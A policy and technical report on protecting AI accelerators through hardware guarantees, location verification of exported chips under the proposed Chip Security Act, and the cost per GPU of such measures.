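### Four routes to protected hardware

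These delays depend on how much of the hardware has to change. Petrie and Aarne compare software, firmware, retrofitted parts and changes to the accelerator itself. The table uses their estimates, except that the figure for simple firmware checks comes from the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*

| Route | Time to first use | Chip maker's help | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Basic versions exist | Little beyond features already on sale | Weak if the owner can open the machine; cannot block other software |
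| Firmware | Months for simple checks, 2–4 years for a fuller system | Essential, because the maker has to sign it | Stops most software attacks, but some physical attacks defeat it |
| Retrofit | 1–3 years for tamper evidence, 2–4 for a full system | Useful, sometimes avoidable | Depends on the enclosure |
| Integrated hardware | 1–4 years | Essential | Potentially the strongest |

Software is the furthest along. EQTY Lab, for example, uses keys inside the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the code and data that a machine loads. An auditor who later receives the code and data can check that they match the record. This depends on confidential computing, which Supermicro now advertises with encrypted NVLink in *Secure AI*. Other software is less mature. OPAQUE has published an open standard for locking a model's weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence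 instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

Firmware could add enforcement without new parts. Petrie and Aarne suggest using it for operating licences, which the authority would renew only after auditors had seen evidence of permitted use. The owner must not be able to install the agreed firmware for an inspection and remove it afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several remedies, including a hardware counter that reveals firmware swaps and randomly timed checks that the chip must answer quickly.

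Retrofitting also works on older accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think this could be especially important for countries that are not allowed to buy NVIDIA's newest chips, because they will keep using older ones for longer.

### Estimates for integrated hardware

Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs and get them into production. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for an older generation to stop being useful for frontier development, an estimate based on Epoch AI's figures. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

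Ansari uses an estimate that Aarne and colleagues published in 2024 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. They expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, and sufficiently wide deployment to take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two estimates have similar totals, but this is only weak confirmation because Aarne worked on both.

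Petrie and Aarne count from when the accelerator maker begins active work. If every leading maker had begun in December 2026, their estimate would give a date between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The CNAS estimate would give a date between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Protection that could withstand attack by a state may take longer. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites the same CNAS report's estimate of 4 to 8 years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware. The post subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres, which gives 6 to 12 years from early 2026. The post describes the subtraction as quite uncertain, and without it the range is 7 to 13 years.

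Much of the design time goes into verification, which means checking before manufacture that a design does what it should. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer from RTL to Silicon* puts verification at up to 70% of a chip project's effort. Chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%, so the effort per chip rises by about a quarter each year and doubles about every three years.

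AI may shorten the design work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that produced a compiler, a small operating system and a chip design in seven days, with a formal statement of what had been verified at each step. The first version of the chip had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 came from computer-checked proofs, and AI agents wrote the circuit descriptions for the rest. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor with about 1.1 billion transistors, so the result shows what is possible for a small security block but doesn't yet justify cutting years from the estimates. Faster design also wouldn't speed up manufacturing or the replacement of old chips.

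### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose every new chip is protected from some date onwards and nobody scraps the old ones. If installed computing power grows g-fold each year, then after t years

unprotected share = 1 ÷ gᵗ

Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI's finding that the installed computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the unprotected share falls to 10% in 2.8 years. The table gives the results for other rates.

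| Growth per year | Years until half is unprotected | Years until 10% is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 2.3-fold | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The ten-month doubling time dates from early 2025, but recent shipments allow a rough check. At the pace of late 2026, NVIDIA would ship 864,000 Rubin GPUs a year in its NVL72 racks, which together would have as much 8-bit computing power as 7.6 million H100s. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are on average as fast as an H100, this one product adds 38% a year. For the total to grow 2.3-fold in a year, all new chips together would have to add 3.4 times as much as the Rubin racks do. That seems plausible, because Vera Rubin brought in only $20 billion of NVIDIA's $115.8 billion revenue in its first quarter, and other companies also make accelerators. If the average chip is twice as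 fast as an H100, new chips would have to add nearly seven times as much. The 2.3-fold rate is therefore still a reasonable working figure, but this check can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed since 2025.

If growth slowed, unprotected chips would stay important for longer. Petrie and Aarne doubt that growth can continue at this pace after 2030, because AI would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A treaty that limited chip production would also prolong the importance of unprotected chips, so it would also need to require that old hardware be retrofitted or scrapped.

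The formula also applies only if every maker takes part. If a fifth of new computing power came from makers who added no protection, the unprotected share after 2.8 years would be 28% instead of 10%, and it would never fall below 20%. Ansari warns that this problem may grow. Hardware rules are feasible partly because few companies can make advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to decline over about the same period that research and deployment would take.

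The share of old chips can fall while their number stays the same. In this example, all 20.2 million unprotected chips would still be running when they made up 10% of the total, enough for nearly 10,000 clusters as large as the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Waiting for old chips to be replaced can therefore work for a rule about frontier models, which need more computing power every year, but it works much less well for a fixed cap on computing power that old chips can still exceed.

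Delays in design make this worse. At 2.3-fold growth, a three-year wait for the first protected chip lets the unprotected stock grow twelvefold.

### The proposed research programme

Petrie and Aarne outline a programme that an organisation outside the chip industry could run for $10 million to $100 million. The table gives their estimates of the work involved in the programme's four projects.

| Project | Main result | Person-years |
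|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Tested combination of seals, locks and cameras | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Study of existing NICs (2–4) and an open-source circuit design (10–40) | 12–44 |
| Record of computation | A language for describing AI jobs, with checks (20), and translation tools (4) | About 24 |
| Automatic rule checks | Basic checks (4) and more advanced ones (10 or more) | 4–14 or more |

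The third project would produce what they consider the most significant breakthrough. While a job ran, the CPU or accelerator would declare how each block of memory was about to change. The guarantee processor would record these declarations and recalculate a random sample of them. Software from the fourth project could then check the record against a rule without showing the record to an auditor. If this approach proved too hard, the same processor and enclosure could run simpler software that guesses the type of work from patterns of use.

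The projects total 42 to about 92 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, that costs $13 million to $28 million, which leaves much of the larger budget for buying accelerators, manufacturing test chips and paying outsiders to attack the design. A team of 25 could do the work in 1.7 to 3.7 years if the projects ran in parallel, but each project depends on earlier ones. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that a retrofit or firmware version could be deployed in 2 to 4 years, but only if it is easy to integrate with current hardware. Otherwise, deployment has to wait for the accelerator makers to build the parts in themselves.

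The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a narrower programme costing around $30 million over three years. It would develop a prototype that works in a realistic environment (level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale), then give the open design to industry. If chip makers started their own work only after those three years, Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware would grow to between 6.7 and 10.9 years. The proposal therefore includes regular contact with chip designers and cloud companies from the start.

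### Progress against the 2024 and 2025 plans

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the necessary mechanisms at readiness levels 2 to 6 and aimed to bring them all to level 7 or above by the end of the effort. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering, including flexHEG designs, at level 2 or 3 and cited a finding that no functional prototypes of such mechanisms existed.

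The finding needs some qualification, because developers had shown an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million that month from two funders, the SFF and the Future of Life Institute, which is less than half the minimum budget that Petrie and Aarne later proposed. It also says that no flexHEG projects were still active and that progress seemed to have stalled, because hardware security needs a lot of money and may bring in little revenue. That is one author's account, and a few small teams are still developing tamper-proof enclosures and hardware, but nobody appears to have demonstrated the complete system that the memo described.

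Some of the parts are starting to appear in commercial products. In November 2026 AMD introduced versions of its Versal chips with a sensor die bonded over the whole back of the main die (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). If someone removes or tampers with the sensor die, the chip won't start. AMD calls these the first products based on reconfigurable circuits with built-in protection against attacks from the back. They are not leading AI accelerators, but a designer might be able to use one as the guarantee processor, for which Petrie and Aarne suggest reconfigurable chips.

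Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. They estimate that a retrofit programme started in December 2026 would reach deployment between late 2028 and late 2030. A realistic aim for 2027 would be signed software records on new racks, together with seals and cameras. These could support an agreement about past use. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on these mechanisms can't wait until governments need them, because commercial production takes so long to change.

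### What manufacturing adds

A finished security block that just missed the deadline for one chip generation would have to wait up to two years for the next. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, NVIDIA introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change takes three years from design to rollout, so engineers must be working on more than one generation at once.

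Manufacturers also test samples of a new part before they sell it in volume. One common test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and engineers may have to change the design if a chip fails. A tamper-responsive enclosure also needs the 3,000 device-years of testing for false alarms. This would take a year with 3,000 sealed devices or three months with 12,000, but the larger test would require the developer to build four times as many devices before knowing whether the sensors are reliable.

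Packaging, in which a factory mounts the dies and HBM together, could be another bottleneck. If packaging already limits output and bonding a sensor die makes each package take 10% longer, output would fall by 9% until the factory added more machines. NVIDIA ships 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, so this would mean about 6,500 fewer. If the extra step also ruined 1% of the packages, the factory would lose about 650 more GPUs a month.

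Retrofitted seals avoid this bottleneck. A thousand new racks a month contain 18,000 compute trays, and sealing them at ten minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or about 19 people working full time. Sealing the existing fleet would occupy about 2,700 people for a year, assuming the 20.2 million chips are in servers of eight and a technician and an inspector each spend an hour on every server.

Relying on a single supplier for the protective parts is also risky, since a fault at that firm could stop accelerator production everywhere. A second supplier reduces the risk but has to pass its own tests and security audit. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest three chips from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and decide by majority, so that one sabotaged chip could not approve forbidden work by itself. But they warn that more suppliers might make it easier to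 sabotage the accelerator through one bad chip.

### Proving that the factory made the audited design

An audit of the design is useful only if the factory follows that design. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that the risk of a hardware Trojan, a malicious change hidden in a chip, is greatest during design and manufacture. An enclosure added later would also protect any Trojan already in the chip. The 2024 memo excluded the security of the assembly chain, so its timetable allowed no time for securing it.

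*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors have to check both that the design has no backdoors and that the chips match it. They also need to know that the chip's secret keys were created securely and that the designer can't misuse its usual power to sign firmware updates. Otherwise, the designer could install malicious firmware even on a perfectly made chip.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes locking some factory machines so that they can make only the approved guarantee processor. Changing the design would require permission from an international body's representative. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen test sites, and inspectors would examine a sample under a microscope. To get a backdoor through, an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, steer the affected batch to a corrupt test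 site and hope that the sample included none of the affected chips.

The microscope examination is slow and destroys the chip, because technicians have to remove and scan up to 100 layers. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes a quick test of every device's power use first, with the microscope reserved for devices that give unusual results. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of a month's 72,000 GPUs. If inspectors chose chips at random, they would have to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the power test flagged half of the altered chips and 1% of the unaltered ones, a third of the flagged chips would be altered, and inspectors would have to take apart only eight of them for the same chance. But some alterations may hardly change a chip's power use, so inspectors should still take apart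 a few chips that passed.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available methods and concluded that none is sufficient alone. They recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral organisations and strictest for the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. This favours a separate guarantee processor, whose design would seldom change, over security circuits spread across each new accelerator.

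The checks don't have to delay every shipment. If a detailed examination took three months, NVIDIA would ship another 216,000 Rubin GPUs in the meantime. The authority could let buyers use these GPUs at once but refuse to accept certificates from a batch until its sample had passed. This would work for verification, but for enforcement the authority would have to keep the chips locked until the sample passed, and the owner would lose three months of a useful life of about four years.

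## Location checks on exported chips and the dispute over feasibility

Most of the protection described so far is years from use, but the US Congress may soon require a much simpler check that exported AI chips have not ended up in forbidden countries. The check needs no enclosure or guarantee processor, yet the chip industry's trade association has called it potentially infeasible. The dispute is therefore a useful test of how far to trust claims about the burden of such requirements.

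The proposed law is a response to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, as Caro (2026) recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*.

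### How the reply time limits the distance

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and records the time taken.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

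Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The greatest possible distance is

distance = signal speed × (reply time − signing time) ÷ 2

where the signing time is the shortest time in which the chip can produce a signature. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a company says its GPUs are in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a reply in 7 milliseconds. If the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling, so the chip is within

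200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 28 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than light in glass, so a cautious verifier would use 300 kilometres per millisecond. That raises the limit to 750 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China.

The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can appear further away than it is but never nearer. This makes the method harder to spoof than GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

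The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the signal's round trip took less than 1.4 milliseconds, based on the speed of light in fibre. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip that really is in Vietnam could fail this test. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a specific warehouse.

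### What the check needs from the chip

The chip needs a secret key that its owner can't copy, firmware that signs quickly, and a network path to the landmark. NVIDIA's accelerators already have a key for attestation, and Transformer reports that a firmware update could supply the rest. The signing time also has to be steady, because every millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

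Nothing else in the rack has to change. The chip keeps its cold plate and its place on the board, and NVLink traffic doesn't pass through any new part. A million chips each replying once a day would produce only about 12 signatures a second. By comparison, encrypting NVLink on Blackwell slowed training by 11–13%.

The landmarks should also be cheap. If the system needs 500 servers that each cost $25,000 a year to run, the total would be $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 for each of a million exported GPUs. Over four years, that is $50 per GPU, about 0.1% of a $43,000 purchase price. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by a US think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That would not pay for 500 such servers, but both figures are very small compared with the price of the chips.

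The network path is the most difficult requirement to meet. Some operators deliberately keep their GPUs off the internet, and others route traffic through distant offices, which would make a chip seem far away even if it were in the right place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems regularly check that they can still reach one another. This doesn't show where the systems are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection.

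### What CSET found

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed location checks in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. It judged each method on four criteria: whether outsiders can verify the result, whether they can repeat the check, how accurate it is and how secure it is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise lists five categories of method: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and electronic location. Only visits and signal-delay checks, or pings, met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

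The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of visits and pings. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET also expects the advantage of pings to grow as exports increase, because an inspector has to travel to every new site, whereas a landmark can check more chips at little extra cost.

CSET concludes that location checks are possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns of significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

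A missing reply gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that a chip has left the country. The chip may be broken, in storage or behind a new firewall. At Lablup's failure rate, about 31,000 of every million GPUs would need a physical repair each year, and many of them would stop replying for a while. Large diversions would be easier to recognise. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A site that still had all of its 8,000 GPUs would need only about 120 repairs in that time, so inspectors would have good reason to visit if all 8,000 stopped replying.

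CSET therefore recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up leads. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so the designer often doesn't know where it should be. CSET also wants a single body to track each chip's intended location, even after several sales, and an independent organisation to run the landmarks. Much of the work in a location check is therefore record-keeping and investigating leads, which a comparison of hardware costs would miss.

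### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year. A House committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

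Huizenga's (2026) version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let Commerce choose among several methods and vary them by region and company. The table lists the three methods that the amendment describes in most detail. The amendment uses "attestations" to mean statements by companies, unlike the signed statements from chips described earlier.

| Method | Change to the chip | What it relies on | Main weakness |
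|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections or inventories at the buyer's site | None | Access for inspectors | Chips can move between visits |
| Company attestations | None | A reliable company's continuous control of the chips | The company reports on itself |
| Pings | Software or firmware | A protected key and a network path | Someone who copies the key can fake replies |

The amendment covers exported products for AI data centres. It excludes chips in the United States, ordinary CPUs and network switches. Commerce could require companies to report when a check fails or they find evidence of tampering. It could also waive the rules if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

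Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue a final rule. Within two years, it would also have to assess stronger protection, including ways to prevent tampering, their effect on chip performance and the cost of defeating them on a large scale. Designers of secure enclosures lack figures for that effect and cost. Commerce could then require the stronger protection within another two years. If the law took effect at the end of December 2026 with these deadlines, the final rule would be due by the end of 2027, and Commerce could require the stronger protection by about the end of 2030.

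The Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it. Congressional negotiators released their text of the bill on 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days. The final wording and deadlines may differ from Huizenga's June amendment.

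The bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop NVIDIA from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) gives Foster's account and adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

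Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and he admits that NVIDIA "never put anything in writing", so his account is weak evidence by itself. NVIDIA's later actions are more persuasive. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. It also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

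NVIDIA had announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the tool could also indicate which country the chips were in, but that NVIDIA would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and reports no start date for the new requirement. NVIDIA would also be checking its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET's independent operator would avoid.

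The claim that rough location checks are infeasible is therefore hard to defend. A fairer criticism is that they are untested, since no one has yet shown that the software can catch smugglers who are trying to deceive it. The June amendment also reduces the technical risk, because companies could comply through inspections or attestations where Commerce accepted them.

NVIDIA objects more broadly to built-in controls, under the public slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has a commercial reason to do so, because buyers who suspect its chips contain such controls may choose another supplier. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned the company over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and shut down remotely, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The engineering and law professor John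 Villasenor likewise warns in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. The June amendment says only that nothing in the Act may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. That is not a clear ban on such controls, so opponents have some reason to worry about what Commerce might require after its later assessments, although the first round of rules is likely to be mild.

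Security is also disputed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could weaken the systems they are meant to protect. New firmware can contain flaws, and a flaw in firmware shared by every exported chip could affect them all. The risk is smaller if the GPU has no direct internet connection. Software on the server could receive the random number, pass it to the GPU and return the signature, so the new firmware would only have to sign the number.

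### Why the key still needs protection

A ping shows the location of whatever holds the key. Suppose a smuggler extracts the keys from the 72 GPUs in a rack and copies them to a cheap computer in Johor, where the rack is supposed to be. The rack can then go to Shenzhen while the computer answers the pings from Johor. If the keys stay in the GPUs, the computer can only forward each random number to China and wait for the signature, and the extra delay reveals the smuggling.

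How well the key must resist attack depends on the profit from smuggling. If a smuggler makes $10,000 on each GPU, a physical attack that costs $50,000 per chip isn't worthwhile. But if $1 million of research uncovers a firmware flaw that releases the key of any chip, a smuggler with 8,000 GPUs pays $125 for each. A location check therefore needs secure firmware first, and then enough physical resistance to make attacks on individual chips unprofitable.

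Tamper-evident seals add little here, since a smuggler has no reason to bring the chip back for inspection. The key needs a tamper-resistant or tamper-responsive barrier. This barrier could be much smaller than the enclosures described earlier, because it has to cover only the key and the circuit that signs with it, but the chip designer would have to build it in. The June amendment would not direct Commerce to require such a physical change for location checks. The checks could be introduced within a year partly because they rely on the protection that chips already have.

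Inspections help with this weakness too. An inspector in Johor could detect the fraud without special equipment by seeing one small computer where the records list a rack.

### What location doesn't show about use

Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip is computing or for whom. A Chinese company could rent 2,048 GPUs in Malaysia for 56 days and repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3, and every chip would pass its location checks. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips in overseas data centres are already running Chinese models for users. The AI Overwatch Act includes language on this kind of remote access, but enforcing it would require records of customers or workloads, which location checks can't supply.

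The same limit applies to chips that the United States allows into China. Pings could show that the chips were in China, but not whether they were with a permitted customer or a military one in the same city. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines rules under which some researchers estimated that Chinese buyers could legally acquire nearly a million H200s, although NVIDIA has since stopped selling them there. The institute argues that such controls depend on credible audits once the chips are in China, where the United States has little leverage.

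A location check also leaves a smuggled chip working. If the owner blocks the pings, the authority learns only that the chip has stopped responding. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would turn the check into a means of enforcement, and smugglers would then gain more from breaking into the chip than from faking its location.

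## Adding up the cost and choosing between complete designs

A location check costs about $50 per GPU over four years and hardly slows it down. Most other protections have several drawbacks. A sealed tray with encrypted links, for example, needs extra parts and a little more power, runs some jobs more slowly and stays out of service longer when it breaks. To compare such designs, a buyer needs to combine these effects into one figure, the increase in the cost of a unit of useful work.

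### The cost of useful work

The formula is

extra cost = (1 + added cost) ÷ ((1 − slowdown) × (1 − downtime)) − 1

Added cost is what the owner pays for the protection, as a share of what the machine would otherwise cost to buy and run. It includes extra parts, energy, inspection and a share of the one-off engineering. Slowdown is the share of output lost while the machine is running, and downtime is the share of time that the protection keeps it from running at all. With 2% added cost, 3% slowdown and 1% downtime, the result is

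1.02 ÷ (0.97 × 0.99) − 1 ≈ 6.2%

Only 2 of those 6.2 percentage points would appear on an invoice. The other 4.2 are lost work, which counts as a cost because the owner still pays for the whole machine when it produces less.

Published slowdowns need checking before they go into the formula. If a training step takes 12% longer, the owner loses 10.7% of the output, and the cost per step rises by 12%. Treating the 12% as lost output would wrongly put the rise in cost at 13.6%. Test conditions can also distort the figures. In one early run, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% slowdown from confidential computing, but the true figure was 2%. Earlier tests had left the GPU in a faulty state, which a reboot cleared.

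### Rack prices in 2026

The often-quoted price of $3 million for an NVL72 rack applies to the GB200. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the GB300 version at just under $5 million, based on purchase orders for small quantities. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that cloud companies pay about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. The research firm Bernstein expects $9.1 million, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Most of the difference comes from memory, because Bernstein expects the price of HBM to rise from about $17 a gigabyte to $53 in 2027.

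*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates the cost of an hour of GPU time, including electricity and the data centre, for an operator that owns the machines. The table combines these estimates with the rack prices.

| Rack | Price | Price per GPU | Cost per GPU-hour | Cost per GPU over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | $3.1 million | $43,000 | $1.84 | $64,000 |
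| GB300 NVL72 | $5.0 million | $69,000 | $2.36 | $83,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $7.8–9.1 million | $108,000–126,000 | $3.57 | $125,000 |

The $125,000 is probably too low, because at Bernstein's price the purchase alone would use it up. The next generation will cost even more. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that estimate for the rack that follows Vera Rubin.

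The price per GPU includes a share of the CPUs, memory, switches and everything else in the rack. The Rubin GPU alone costs about $55,000, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. A supplier who promises to add "2%" could therefore mean $1,100, based on the GPU alone, or $2,200, based on the full price per GPU.

### The burden in dollars per GPU

The next table applies the formula to one Vera Rubin GPU in a sealed tray. The percentages come from the example above, and the other inputs are assumptions chosen to show the relative size of each item.

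| Item | Assumption | Cost per GPU over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parts | 2% of a $7.8 million rack | $2,170 |
| One-off engineering | $100 million spread over 864,000 GPUs | $120 |
| Energy | 1% more power, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $110 |
| Inspection | 300 visits a year at $1,000 each, for 10,000 GPUs | $120 |
| Slower work | 3% | $3,950 |
| Downtime | 1% | $1,330 |
| Total | 6.2% | $7,800 |

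A 1% slowdown costs about as much as $1,250 of extra parts per GPU, so it usually pays to buy better parts if they avoid a slowdown. Cooling is a good example. Data Gravity cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $56,000 for the liquid-cooling parts in a Vera Rubin rack. Doubling them to suit a sealed enclosure would add $780 per GPU, which is less than the owner would lose if the chips had to run 1% slower to stay cool. (Bernstein's figure for cooling is $160,000, which would make it $2,200.)

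The same reasoning applies to the NIC. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives another Bernstein breakdown, in which NICs make up 2–3% of the cost of a data centre. If a version with a guarantee processor cost 50% more, it would add 1–1.5% to the total. That is affordable if the card keeps up with the network, but a cheaper card that slowed the whole cluster by 2% would be worse value.

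The engineering cost per GPU is low only when many GPUs share it. The table spreads the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's research budget over a year of Rubin production. If only 10,000 GPUs used the design, engineering would cost $10,000 per GPU. Outside monitoring has an advantage on this cost. If five engineers, each paid $300,000 a year, took six months to build the demonstration device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, their time would cost $750,000, or $7.50 per GPU at a site with 100,000 GPUs.

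Guards also cost less per GPU at large sites. The ten guard posts described earlier cost $4.5 million a year. Over four years, that is $180 per GPU at a site with 100,000 GPUs and $1,800 at a site with 10,000. The number of guards may be a bigger obstacle than their cost. Bernstein estimates that even the largest data centres need only 8 to 10 employees, so the 45 guards would outnumber the staff by more than four to one.

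Extra energy costs little unless power is scarce. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre has room for 3,557 Vera Rubin racks and spends about $1.3 billion a year on electricity, compared with $7.9 billion in depreciation. But if each rack needed 1% more power and the site couldn't get any more, the owner would have to leave out about 35 racks, which would reduce output as a slowdown would.

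Downtime depends on whether a repair stops one tray or the whole job. A site with 10,000 GPUs needs about 310 repairs a year at Lablup's failure rate. If each repair keeps a four-GPU tray out of use for two extra days until an inspector arrives, the site loses 0.07% of its GPU time. If each repair instead stops a job on all 10,000 GPUs for an extra 15 minutes, the site loses 0.9%. Sealed spare trays that can join a job quickly therefore save more GPU time than faster inspectors.

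### How much is too much

Researchers have proposed limits on the burden, but none comes from a survey of buyers or a model of the market. Petrie and Aarne propose 1–2% normally, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level support, and call these figures "a rough guess". Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, because political and commercial acceptance will probably depend on it.

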